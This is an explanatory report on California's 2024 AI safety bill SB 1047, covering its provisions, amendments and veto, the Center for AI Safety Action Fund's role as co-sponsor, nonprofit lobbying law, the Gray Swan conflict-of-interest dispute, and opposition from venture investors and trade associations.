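# Research organizations as advocates in the fight over California's SB 1047

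## The bill, its course through the legislature, and the roles open to experts

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on the companies that train the most expensive AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February. Both houses of the legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Congress had passed nothing comparable, and most of the leading American AI companies have their headquarters in California, so a state law would have applied to much of the industry.

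The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, helped write SB 1047 and campaigned for it. Investors, trade associations, professors and think tanks published analyses for or against the bill. Many of these people knew the subject well and were also parties to the fight. Judging what they said requires some knowledge of the bill's text and when it was amended, because a claim that was true of the April version could be false by August.

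### What the bill required

The bill classified AI models by the size and cost of their training, the computation that adjusts a model's internal numbers (its weights) using large amounts of data. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a pre-hearing analysis by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the June version. Training a "covered model" had to both take more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at the market price of cloud computing. Staff noted that models this advanced were not yet known to exist.

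A developer who fine-tuned a covered model, meaning trained it further on new data, also created a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. In August, Wiener added a minimum cost of $10 million for fine-tuning. CalMatters (2024), a nonprofit newsroom that covers California politics, reported that figure and the $100 million threshold for training a model when the bill passed. A startup that spent less than $10 million adapting someone else's free model had no developer's duties.

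The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included casualties or damage on the same scale caused by a model acting on its own, if a human doing the same thing would be committing a serious or violent felony, and other harms to public safety of comparable severity. The bill did not cover biased hiring software or job losses, which were left to other bills.

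Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and tampering, build the means to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. In the protocol, which was the central requirement, the developer had to name the tests that would show whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, state when it would order a shutdown, and explain how it could revise the document. Senior staff were responsible for carrying out the protocol. The state did not prescribe any tests, so each developer chose its own and had to follow the protocol it wrote.

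The bill required developers to assess whether a model could cause critical harm, and to put safeguards against such harm in place, before releasing it. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could keep training and evaluating the model but could not release it or use it for anything else.

"Full shutdown" meant stopping the training or running of a covered model and any copies the developer controlled. Opponents called this a kill switch, as did the legislature's own staff in April, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). The worry was that nobody could publish a model for free download if its developer had to be able to shut down every copy. Assembly staff replied in June that the duty covered only copies the developer controlled.

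The final text added a requirement that developers hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2026 to examine their compliance, according to the official digest, available in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). Developers would also have had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance and report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights. The June version gave them 72 hours to report an incident. Developers would still have tested their own models, and the auditor would have checked only whether they had met their duties, although Fortune (2024) reported that the bill called for third-party testing.

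Employees and contractors who had reasonable cause to think that a developer was breaking the rules, or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, could report it to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, and the developer could not stop or punish them. The attorney general could sue, and under the June version the penalty was up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for a later one. For a model that cost $100 million by that measure, the maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million.

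The bill also required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to identify any customer who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. Another provision dealt with planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The final version required only that a consortium draw up a framework for CalCompute, and only if a later state budget paid for the work.

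### From intent bill to veto

Wiener first proposed the idea in September 2023 with SB 294. It was an intent bill, a placeholder that states what its author plans to legislate but creates no duties. The 2024 dates and most of the votes below come from BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, a copy of the legislature's action history. The Assembly's floor vote comes from the roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024).

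| Date | Step | Vote | Main change to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Wiener files SB 294 | – | Statement of intent only |
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 | – | First full text |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 | |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 | |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 | Further amendments before the floor vote |
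| 21 May | Senate floor | 32–1 | |
| 5 June | Wiener amends the bill in the Assembly | – | $100 million threshold |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 | End of the limited duty exemption; new Board of Frontier Models |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 | |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3 | Reasonable care replaces reasonable assurance; no perjury clause; no Frontier Model Division; penalties only after harm or under imminent threat |
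| 28 August | Assembly floor | 48–16 | |
| 29 August | Senate agrees to the Assembly's amendments | 30–9 | |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes the bill | – | |

Newsom's main objection was that a model's size and cost were a poor guide to its danger. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but neither house tried. An override takes 27 votes in the Senate, the figure that the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024) lists beside the bills, and SB 1047 had received 30 there. It takes 54 in the Assembly, where the bill had received 48.

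Under the March text, a model was also covered if developers could expect it to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with 10^26 operations. As methods improved and computing got cheaper, that clause would eventually have covered models that cost fairly little to train. The cost threshold added by amendment in June prevented this.

The limited duty exemption began in the March text as a "positive safety determination." Before training started, a developer could declare that it could reasonably exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability, allowing a margin for safety and for later modifications. This declaration, which the developer had to certify under penalty of perjury, freed it from most of the other duties. Removing the exemption in June simplified the bill but required every developer of a covered model to write a protocol, however harmless it believed the model to be.

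The threat of perjury stayed in the bill after the exemption was removed. Wiener took it out in August, when he also replaced the "reasonable assurance" standard with "reasonable care," as the Los Angeles Times reported in *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). Under the old standard, a developer needed a protocol that gave good grounds for confidence that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk. Under the new one, a developer had to behave as a careful developer would. Courts know the reasonable care test well, since Californians are already liable for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, as Senate Judiciary Committee staff had pointed out in April.

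The August text also removed the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office that would have reviewed filings, accredited auditors and charged fees. Developers would report to the attorney general instead, and the Government Operations Agency, an existing department, would update the definition of a covered model from 2027 with the new board's approval. The June text had already limited injunctions and damages to cases of harm or imminent risk to the public, and the August text set a similar limit on the large civil penalties.

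Most of these changes softened the bill, but the final text moved the start of mandatory outside audits up to 2026, from 2028 in the June text.

### Author, sponsor, supporter

In Congress, the sponsor of a bill is the legislator who introduces it. California calls that legislator the author and uses "sponsor" for an outside organization that asks for the bill, helps draft it and campaigns for it. An online encyclopedia entry, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, calls Wiener the sponsor in the congressional sense, but in California's terms he was the author.

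Senator Scott Wiener's office listed the author, co-authors and sponsors of SB 1047 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Wiener was the author, and Senators Richard Roth, Susan Rubio and Henry Stern were co-authors, meaning legislators who add their names to a colleague's bill. The three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of CAIS; Economic Security California Action, an economic advocacy group; and Encode Justice, a youth organization concerned with AI.

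A sponsor typically gives the author draft language and background papers, finds witnesses for the hearings, recruits other groups, and helps negotiate amendments. It has no vote, and the author decides what goes into the text. A supporter does far less. The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, signed on as a supporter, and Elon Musk did roughly the same by posting on X that California should probably pass the bill. Neither had to defend each clause. Sponsorship is also public. Committee staff named all three sponsors in their April analysis, so any senator who read it knew that an AI safety group was sponsoring the bill.

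### What tax law lets a research nonprofit do

Section 501(c)(3) of the federal Internal Revenue Code, which covers charities and most research nonprofits, allows tax-exempt organizations to lobby as long as attempts to influence legislation do not make up a "substantial part" of their activities. People often say that charities may not lobby at all, and tend to confuse this limit with the section's complete ban on campaigning for or against candidates in elections.

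"Substantial" has no fixed meaning in the statute, and the Internal Revenue Service weighs the time and money a charity devotes to lobbying. A charity that wants a clearer limit can choose a spending test under section 501(h). It may then spend on lobbying 20 percent of the first $500,000 of its annual spending on charitable purposes, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000, and 5 percent of the remainder, up to a total of $1 million. For a nonprofit with $10 million of such spending, the limit is $650,000. A charity may use no more than a quarter of its lobbying limit to urge the general public to contact legislators.

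Some work on a bill does not count as lobbying under this test. A charity may publish nonpartisan research on pending legislation, and may reach a conclusion about it, if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own view and does not directly urge them to act. It may also give technical advice to a legislative committee that asks for it in writing.

Section 501(c)(4) covers "social welfare" organizations, which may lobby without the ceiling that applies to charities, as long as the lobbying serves their purpose. However, donors cannot deduct their gifts as charitable contributions. A research charity that wants to lobby heavily for a bill therefore often sets up a separate 501(c)(4) body with its own accounts, as CAIS did with the Action Fund. CAIS could lawfully have done some lobbying itself, but only up to the ceiling.

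### Issue advocates and honest brokers

Tax law limits how much an organization may lobby but sets no standard for how its experts should behave. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), a book about scientists in politics, the political scientist Roger Pielke describes roles experts can take, including issue advocate and honest broker. An issue advocate argues for one course of action and so narrows the decision-maker's choices. An honest broker sets out or clarifies the range of choices and leaves the decision to the person with the authority to make it.

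Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Action Fund, acted as an issue advocate when he welcomed the final vote by saying, "We will be safer with SB 1047." An honest broker might have given Newsom a paper that laid out four options (sign the bill, wait for Congress, require disclosure alone, or license the largest developers) and estimated what each would cost and prevent. The U.S. Congress once had a standing body for this kind of work, the Office of Technology Assessment, but closed it in 1995.

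Pielke accepts advocacy as legitimate, since democracies need people to argue for things and experts are citizens too. He objects to what he calls stealth issue advocacy, where experts claim to speak only for the science while steering their audience towards one option. By that measure, a registered sponsor raises fairly little concern, because everyone knows what it wants. Researchers who had already picked a side before producing a supposedly neutral study are the harder cases.

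The accuracy of a claim is a separate matter from the expert's role, their interest in the outcome, and whether an audience believes them. Reports of the Assembly vote of 28 August are a small example. The official roll call was 48–16. Wiener's office, which had every reason to want a wide margin, announced 49–15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. CalMatters and Fortune had nothing to gain, but CalMatters reported 48–15 and Fortune reported 41–9, the least accurate of the three figures.

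The vote counts probably differ for innocent reasons. Assembly members can sometimes change their votes after the first count, and the Assembly recorded one such change on another bill that same day. Forty-one is also a bare majority in the 80-seat house, so Fortune may have reported the count at the moment the bill reached that number.

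## The Center for AI Safety Action Fund as co-sponsor

CAIS was a research organization before it took part in legislation. It did technical research on AI safety. In 2023 it published a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, which many leading researchers and executives signed. Its executive director, the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks, also became president of the Action Fund.

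### From a senator's inquiry to a lobbying arm

Wiener became interested in the subject through people he met in San Francisco. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author supported SB 1047 and drew on anonymous sources in the campaign for it, traces the bill partly to "AI salons" that Wiener attended in 2023. Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund gave a similar account on the podcast 80,000 Hours in August 2024, saying that Wiener picked up the issue in conversation, filed his intent bill, and then looked for organizations that could help turn it into detailed legislation.

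CAIS had already formed the Action Fund by then, in July 2023, according to the fund's first tax return, reproduced by Intellispect, a database of nonprofit filings. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, a podcast episode from May 2024, Calvin said that CAIS set up the fund partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept getting in touch, and CAIS wanted a body that could do more direct policy work. He added that a 501(c)(3) organization cannot do such work, which overstates the limit on lobbying by charities.

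It therefore seems that Wiener contacted CAIS, CAIS founded the Action Fund in July, Wiener filed SB 294 in September, and he then asked the Action Fund and two other groups to help with a full bill. The fund's stated purpose covered federal as well as state policy, so Wiener's interest was one reason for creating it but probably not the only one.

The Action Fund's two co-sponsors emphasized different issues when Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. His office quoted all three groups that day in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*. Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode Justice, welcomed the place the bill gave to young people's views. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California, talked mostly about the handful of companies that dominate the AI market and about CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster.

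Olle's emphasis fits Astral Codex Ten's account, in which her organization came up with CalCompute and somebody struck a deal to combine both groups' wishes in one bill. Encode Justice's contribution was more visible late in the campaign, when it recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, complained that many of these actors knew little about catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI.

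### Who wrote the bill

Calvin told The Cognitive Revolution that the sponsors gave technical advice, while Wiener and his legislative director made the final decisions about what went into the bill. Three months later he told 80,000 Hours that the sponsors had put "additional technical meat on the bones" of Wiener's intentions. Calvin said that some legislators defer heavily to their staff and outside groups, but that Wiener was closely involved in the details and wanted to be sure he understood and agreed with the approach.

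Critics thought this undersold the sponsors. Pirate Wires, a technology news outlet, wrote that the Action Fund had written the bill "in all but name." Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, credited Hendrycks personally with a big role in the drafting. Wiener gave the critics some support when he said that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted the bill, in the sponsors' joint press release on the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024). But he was answering Newsom's suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis, so he had a reason to stress the experts' part and play down his own.

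These accounts overlap a good deal. Calvin never denied that the sponsors helped draft the bill, as sponsors normally do. Neither he nor Pirate Wires produced drafts showing who wrote which clause. The accounts differ mainly on who controlled the text, and the amendments are useful evidence on that question.

In August, Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division and most of the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* reported that he said he wanted to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and with Newsom while the state had a large budget deficit. Calvin said that the amendments also met a good fraction of the AI company Anthropic's requests. The Action Fund may have agreed with all of these changes, since it wanted a bill that could pass. But the changes responded to pressures on Wiener as a legislator,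 and CalCompute had come from a different sponsor. The Action Fund plausibly supplied much of the technical language, but the evidence doesn't show that it wrote the bill.

### Explaining and campaigning

Once the bill was public, the Action Fund had to defend it, and Calvin did much of this in long interviews, some of them alongside opponents. On The Cognitive Revolution he debated Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, and they appeared together again on the show for *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*. Calvin told listeners in May that the bill's definitions were still open to change and that Wiener wanted suggestions. In August he told KQED that people didn't have to believe in a robot uprising to support the bill, because biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure were reason enough.

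Shortly after Wiener introduced the bill, Hendrycks posted a long thread on X explaining its provisions, with a link to a page that urged visitors to contact their state legislators. The Action Fund paid for that page, according to Pirate Wires. The Action Fund also commissioned a poll in May. On 2 July, Hendrycks testified for the bill before the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which passed it that day.

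By September, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and its co-sponsors, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, were trying to persuade Newsom to sign the bill. By their count, more than 4,000 supporters telephoned his office that month to ask for his signature. The sponsors also listed endorsements from unions, more than 120 employees of leading AI companies and more than 70 academic researchers, and offered journalists interviews with professors, former OpenAI staff and actors. With this work, the Action Fund was campaigning for the bill rather than only giving technical advice.

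### Money

Tax-exempt organizations in the United States file a public annual return, Form 990. Intellispect, a database of these returns, lists the Action Fund's figures for 2023, and Siviq, another such database, lists those for 2024.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $718,870 | $3,577,153 |
| Spending | $139,139 | $2,394,762 |
| Fees to outside lobbyists | $0 | $501,237 |
| Legal fees | $16,415 | $476,914 |
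| Employees | 2 | 4 |
| Hendrycks's pay as president | $0 | $0 |

The $501,237 covers all the fund's payments to outside lobbyists in 2024, for work in Washington as well as Sacramento, so it is not the cost of the SB 1047 campaign. It also excludes the time of the fund's own staff, such as Calvin, who earned about $132,000 in pay and benefits. The fund reported only $164 for advertising, but it also reported $765,098 for miscellaneous services, a broad category that could include other campaign costs.

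California's own lobbying disclosures don't show how much groups spent lobbying on SB 1047 either. CalMatters explains that employers of lobbyists report a total for each quarter and don't have to break it down by bill.

The amount spent on lobbying shows why CAIS wanted a separate organization. CAIS reported revenue of about $6.7 million in its 2022 return, according to Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits. If CAIS had spent all of that on its charitable work in one year, the 501(h) test would have limited its lobbying spending to about $483,000. The Action Fund spent slightly more than that on outside lobbyists alone.

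Less is known about where the Action Fund's money came from. Nearly all of its 2024 revenue, about $3.5 million, was contributions, and the public copy of its tax return omits the donors' names, as the law permits. Cause IQ lists a grant of $5,160,000 from Good Ventures Foundation to CAIS, the Action Fund's parent, and Pirate Wires put CAIS's total grants from the funder Open Philanthropy at around $10 million. Those grants went to the research charity, so they are not evidence of who paid for the lobbying.

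The largest companies on the other side could spend far more than the Action Fund. Google reported more than $10.7 million of state lobbying in the third quarter of 2024, the largest quarterly total by any organization in a decade. However, CalMatters found that nearly $10 million of this went to two associations that advertised against bills to make technology companies pay for journalism. That left roughly $1 million for everything else, including SB 1047. In the same quarter, Amazon spent more than $918,000 and Meta nearly $366,000 on all state issues, according to the Los Angeles newsroom LAist. Even excluding the journalism money, Google and Amazon each spent more on lobbying in three months than the Action Fund paid outside lobbyists in a year.

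### The case for sponsoring openly

The case for a research nonprofit sponsoring a bill depends on three claims: people who understand a danger should say what law is needed, sponsorship is honest because it is public, and the bill's opponents will lobby whether or not researchers do.

Calvin based his argument for the first mainly on the incentives of AI companies. He told 80,000 Hours that competition pushes them to release models quickly, and that their promises to test for serious dangers were voluntary. SB 1047 would have written those promises into law. He thought that if legislators waited for a catastrophe, they would probably pass something cruder. The definitions also had to be right, and a threshold such as 10^26 operations means little to most legislators. People who train or study large models are among the few who can tell them which systems it would cover.

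But knowing how a model might cause harm is different from knowing how a regulator will behave. On The Cognitive Revolution, Ball called AI quite possibly the most powerful general-purpose technology humans have invented, but he still opposed the bill. He expected some industries to use a central regulator to keep AI out of their markets, and preferred to have existing agencies deal with AI in their own fields. The history of the bill's text gives him some support. The Frontier Model Division was a question of institutional design, on which technical researchers had no special authority, and Calvin later conceded that Anthropic had raised fair doubts about whether California could fund and staff it well.

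The sponsorship also made CAIS's research less useful to legislators. After the Action Fund became a sponsor, any CAIS study of whether safety testing works, or what it costs, came from an organization whose sister body was campaigning for mandatory testing. Even if such a study were entirely correct, a legislator would have good reason to have someone else check it before relying on it, and few people are competent to do that. Work that CAIS finished before the bill existed is less affected, because nobody could have shaped it to fit the bill.

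The co-sponsorship was public. Wiener named all three sponsors on the day he introduced the bill, and the Action Fund declared its co-sponsorship on its federal tax return. This was not stealth issue advocacy in Pielke's sense, at least with respect to the organization's aims, which legislators could see. They could not, however, look up who had paid for the campaign.

Openness also did little to protect CAIS. The two organizations kept separate accounts, but they shared Hendrycks, and the Action Fund's press office used CAIS's domain. Even a friendly writer in Astral Codex Ten listed "Center for AI Safety" as the co-sponsor. CAIS had in effect tied its reputation to one bill, including provisions that were later removed, such as the perjury clause. Calvin still had to answer claims that SB 1047 would send startup founders to prison, and he pointed out that perjury requires an intentional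 lie and that Wiener had already removed the clause.

A general call for safety testing would have exposed CAIS to much less criticism, because critics would have had no clauses to attack, but it would also have been much less useful to Wiener. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and a newer group, Secure AI Project, as the sponsors of SB 53, a successor bill that the legislature took up in 2025. The Action Fund was not among them, although that alone does not mean it regretted its part in SB 1047.

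The bill's opponents lobbied plenty too. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that Google and the trade association TechNet had opposed it strongly, though more quietly than the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. If safety researchers had stayed away, legislators would still have heard from the companies, but probably less about the risks.

This is a good argument for somebody to lobby for the bill, but not necessarily for a group attached to a research institute to do it. Google loses little credibility by lobbying, because few people expect it to be neutral about rules for its own products. CAIS depends more on being thought disinterested. It could have answered written technical questions from committees and left the campaign to the other two sponsors. But then it would have had to wait for questions, and could not have recruited allies or bargained over amendments. Wiener had also come looking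 for organizations that would do more than comment. CAIS gave up some perceived independence for more influence over the text, and it is not obvious that it chose wrongly.

### Gray Swan

The Action Fund's open sponsorship of SB 1047 made its position clear but did not disclose the business interests of the people who ran it, which became a problem in July 2024.

On a Tuesday that month, the AI safety company Gray Swan announced its public launch after working out of public view. Hendrycks was a co-founder and, according to the company's website, its chief strategy advisor. Its first products were Shade, a tool for testing AI models, and Cygnet, a language model built to resist misuse. Critics on X quickly suggested that he was promoting a law that would create customers for his own company.

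Hendrycks replied the next day that the audits in SB 1047 were like those of the accounting firm PwC, in that an auditor would check whether a developer had done what it said it did, not whether its testing was good enough. He added that Gray Swan did not intend to sell such audits and that he was not involved in any effort to do so.

Pirate Wires then published a report that quoted these replies and called them "unclear at best, disingenuous at worst." It argued that an auditor would need data, which developers might collect with a tool like Shade, so Gray Swan could profit from the bill without auditing anyone. Pirate Wires also said that Gray Swan could gain power over the industry if its tools became the accepted way to show that a model was safe, and that the company had already won a British government contract worth about £129,000.

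The outlet corrected the report twice. It withdrew its original claim that the bill would let the Frontier Model Division designate the outside auditors. The error mattered because a state office that picked the auditors could have directed business to a favored firm. The division would still have had some influence over the market because it would have accredited auditors.

The other correction concerned the Action Fund's founding. After Calvin contacted Pirate Wires, the outlet added a step to its chronology. In the revised version, Wiener first approached CAIS, CAIS created the Action Fund, and Wiener then asked the fund to co-sponsor the bill. A founding date of July 2023, two months before the intent bill, fits this order.

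On 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) responded in a statement that it had no position on SB 1047, was not and would not become a compliance auditor, and would not design products to satisfy the bill's auditing requirements. It added that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict, and would stay on as an adviser without pay or equity.

Hendrycks had the stronger argument about whether the bill's audits gave him a conflict of interest. The California Legislature's official digest of a late version of the bill describes an audit of "compliance with those provisions," much as he had said. In August, Wiener moved the first mandatory audits up by two years, but Hendrycks had already announced that he would divest. Goldman later summarized the critics as alleging that the bill would make companies use auditing tools, but it required an auditor and a testing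 plan, not any particular tool.

Pirate Wires had the stronger argument on testing. The safety and security protocol would have required developers to run tests, which some would have built themselves and others would have bought. Demand for products like Shade would probably have risen, though only among the few companies able to spend $100 million on training a model. Gray Swan's statement said that its business model was independent of the bill, but its specific promise about products covered only the auditing requirements, not the broader duty to test.

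The claim that Gray Swan would have controlled the standards is much weaker. Developers would have chosen their own tests, and nothing in the bill favored one supplier over another. If Shade had become an industry standard, it would have been because developers preferred it to the alternatives.

So Hendrycks had a modest financial interest in a law he was promoting, through the market for testing rather than audits. No evidence has come out that he shaped a clause to help his company. The timing is more awkward for him, because Gray Swan had not yet launched when he testified on 2 July, so legislators could not have learned of his stake from any public announcement by the company. The Action Fund's policy required officers to disclose conflicts, according to the return on Siviq, but an internal disclosure would not have informed legislators. In 2024 the fund's board had two voting members,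 only one of them independent.

Hendrycks's divestment ended his financial interest before the August amendments and the campaign for Newsom's signature, but it could not change how well that interest had been disclosed during the earlier testimony. Afterwards, he accepted only token pay from AI companies. In November 2024 he told Goldman that he received $1 a year for advising Elon Musk's company xAI and would receive $12 a year for advising Scale AI, a data-labeling company, with no equity in either.

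Supporters have sometimes overstated what Hendrycks gave up. Astral Codex Ten wrote that he had given away about $20 million of equity in an AI company after opponents accused him of a conflict of interest. According to a correction in a footnote to the same post, his Gray Swan stake was worth nowhere near that much, and the $20 million refers to xAI equity that Hendrycks says he turned down. The post does not put a value on the Gray Swan shares he gave up over SB 1047.

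## Venture investors and trade associations against the bill

Hendrycks gave up a stake in one young company, but the bill's most active opponents invest in AI companies as their business. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm, buys shares in startups in the hope that a few will become very valuable. In a letter to Wiener, a16z (2024) said it had more than $35 billion in committed capital and that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI developers. Y Combinator (YC) runs an incubator that advises and invests in about 500 startups a year, according to Bloomberg's *Startups Get Their Own DC Advocate With Y Combinator’s Luther Lowe* (2024).

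Several trade associations also opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses of every kind, publicized a poll against it. Other opponents included Chamber of Progress, a coalition of technology companies that calls itself center-left; the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), which represents investors; and the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta, IBM and many startups.

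### The campaign

Groups representing the largest technology companies had opposed SB 1047 since February, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024). Investors and startup founders became more vocal in May, around the time the Senate passed the bill.

On 19 June, a16z published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an edited podcast conversation in which one of its partners, Midha (2024), said the bill had blindsided founders and investors and asked listeners to call their Assembly members. *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) reported that Chamber of Progress started an online petition the same week. a16z also launched a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*.

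YC organized a letter to legislators that about 140 startups signed, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*. The signatories wanted the people who misuse a model to be held responsible for it. They also warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener called that warning categorically false.

Wiener (2024) answered both firms on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He wrote that he had released a detailed outline in September 2023, that YC was among the first organizations he asked for comments, and that neither firm had yet sent him a detailed proposal. If that is right, YC at least had little reason to feel blindsided.

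On 2 August, a16z replied in a 14-page letter by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. He raised seven objections, including ones to the criminal penalties, the shutdown duty and the treatment of open-source models, and added that the bill was probably open to challenge under the U.S. Constitution. He asked Wiener to reconsider the perjury clause but offered no replacement wording for any provision.

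In the week of the Assembly's floor vote, eight organizations sent Newsom a joint letter asking him to veto the bill (NetChoice, *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom*, 2024). The signatories were NetChoice, Chamber of Progress, the Bay Area Council, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, Engine, Context Fund, TechFreedom and the R Street Institute. Neither a16z nor YC signed it.

YC's head of public policy, Luther Lowe, went through the list of YC companies and asked those the bill might affect to write to the Assembly Judiciary Committee. In late July he invited every AI founder living in Wiener's district to YC's headquarters, and more than 100 people came. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, also attended. Lowe wrote a memo on the discussion and circulated it in Sacramento. On 26 September, at his urging, YC's chief executive, Garry Tan, wrote to Newsom asking him to veto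 the bill.

Nichole Rocha, a technology policy advocate who followed the bill, told Bloomberg that she had never seen a community of startups join big companies in fighting a bill. Lowe said he liked to think the campaign had a big impact on the veto. Newsom repeated several of the founders' concerns, such as the bill's lack of flexibility, but professors and members of Congress had also urged him to reject it, so the overlap is weak evidence of whom he listened to.

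Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and Y Combinator (YC) both hired lobbyists with ties to Newsom. The American Prospect, citing Fast Company, reported that a16z hired Jason Kinney, whose birthday dinner Newsom had attended in breach of the state's COVID rules. YC had never formally lobbied in California before.

State disclosures don't show what these firms spent on SB 1047 either, but figures from the following year give a rough idea of scale. Chamber of Progress and the trade association TechNet each reported spending nearly $200,000 to lobby the California legislature in the first half of 2025, spread over many bills, according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*. In Washington, a16z spent $1.49 million on lobbying in part of 2025, according to *a16z spends $1.49M in Washington lobbying, while rivals mostly sit out*. Neither sum would capture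 an event like Lowe's in July, which probably cost little and let founders, most of them Wiener's constituents by Lowe's account, complain about his bill together.

### Regulate uses, not models

The opponents mainly argued that the law should punish harmful uses of AI, not regulate the models themselves. Midha compared a model to a database, a tool that both good and bad people can use. He said that the number of operations used in training shows little about what a model can do, just as the weight of the steel in a car shows little about what the car can do. He wanted "zero liability at the model layer" and said that holding a developer responsible for a model someone else had modified was like holding a carmaker liable for a driver who had altered the car.

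a16z added a legal version of the argument in August. Federal law already forbids people to make biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks, so a further duty on the toolmaker would bring little benefit and a good deal of cost. American software rules also usually start when a product reaches consumers, whereas SB 1047 would have applied to a developer that never released its model at all.

This argument is persuasive for crimes like fraud, where the police can look for the offender and a court can order compensation, but much less so for critical harm. One more penalty is unlikely to deter someone prepared to kill thousands of people, and no court could compensate for the damage. The argument also doesn't cover a model that acts on its own, because there would be no malicious user to punish. Midha thought that outcome highly unlikely, and the signatories of the joint letter called the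 harms in the bill "entirely theoretical." So the disagreement over the law was mostly about how dangerous models might become.

Freeing developers from all liability for their models would also have gone well beyond defeating the bill because, as Wiener pointed out, people harmed by a model can already sue its developer under ordinary tort law. a16z replied that contracts between developers and users often block negligence claims. But the rule it quoted covers purely financial losses between parties to a contract, and would do little to shield developers from lawsuits by victims of an attack.

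Amendments never won these groups over because they objected to regulating model development itself. Two weeks after a16z's letter, Wiener dropped the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division. The signatories of the joint letter acknowledged good-faith amendments but said that none of them could fix the "fundamental problem" of regulating model development. Hendrycks had predicted that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content" (quoted in Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). He was close to right, at least for any bill that put duties on developers. But this opposition doesn't show that the firms were only protecting their investments, since a firm that sincerely thought such duties were a mistake would also have opposed the bill.

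### Liability and investment

Opponents argued that the bill would do economic harm even if no one was ever fined, because investors commit money years before a court could rule on what a new law means. In early August the bill still required "reasonable assurance" against critical harm, a standard it defined mainly by saying that full certainty was not necessary. a16z accepted that courts would eventually clarify the standard, but expected developers to hold back until they did. It predicted that in the meantime startups would pay outside lawyers, who would tell them to list every conceivable risk, producing documents too long to be of much use to the state.

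Chris Lengerich, the founder of Context Fund, voiced the founders' worry when he told Bloomberg Law that penalties for perjury make sense for statements about the past, but that he couldn't know whether a judge and jury ten years later would agree with his assessment of a future risk. Midha called the bill a "regressive tax" because a large company already employs the lawyers that a small one would have to hire.

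More practically, the joint letter points out that large customers negotiate private discounts on cloud computing, so the average market price behind the bill's threshold is hard to find out. People who finance AI companies know about such discounts, but legislative staff may not. Midha also asked whether researchers' salaries and the cost of acquiring data would count towards the $100 million. The June text had largely settled that by counting only the cost of computing.

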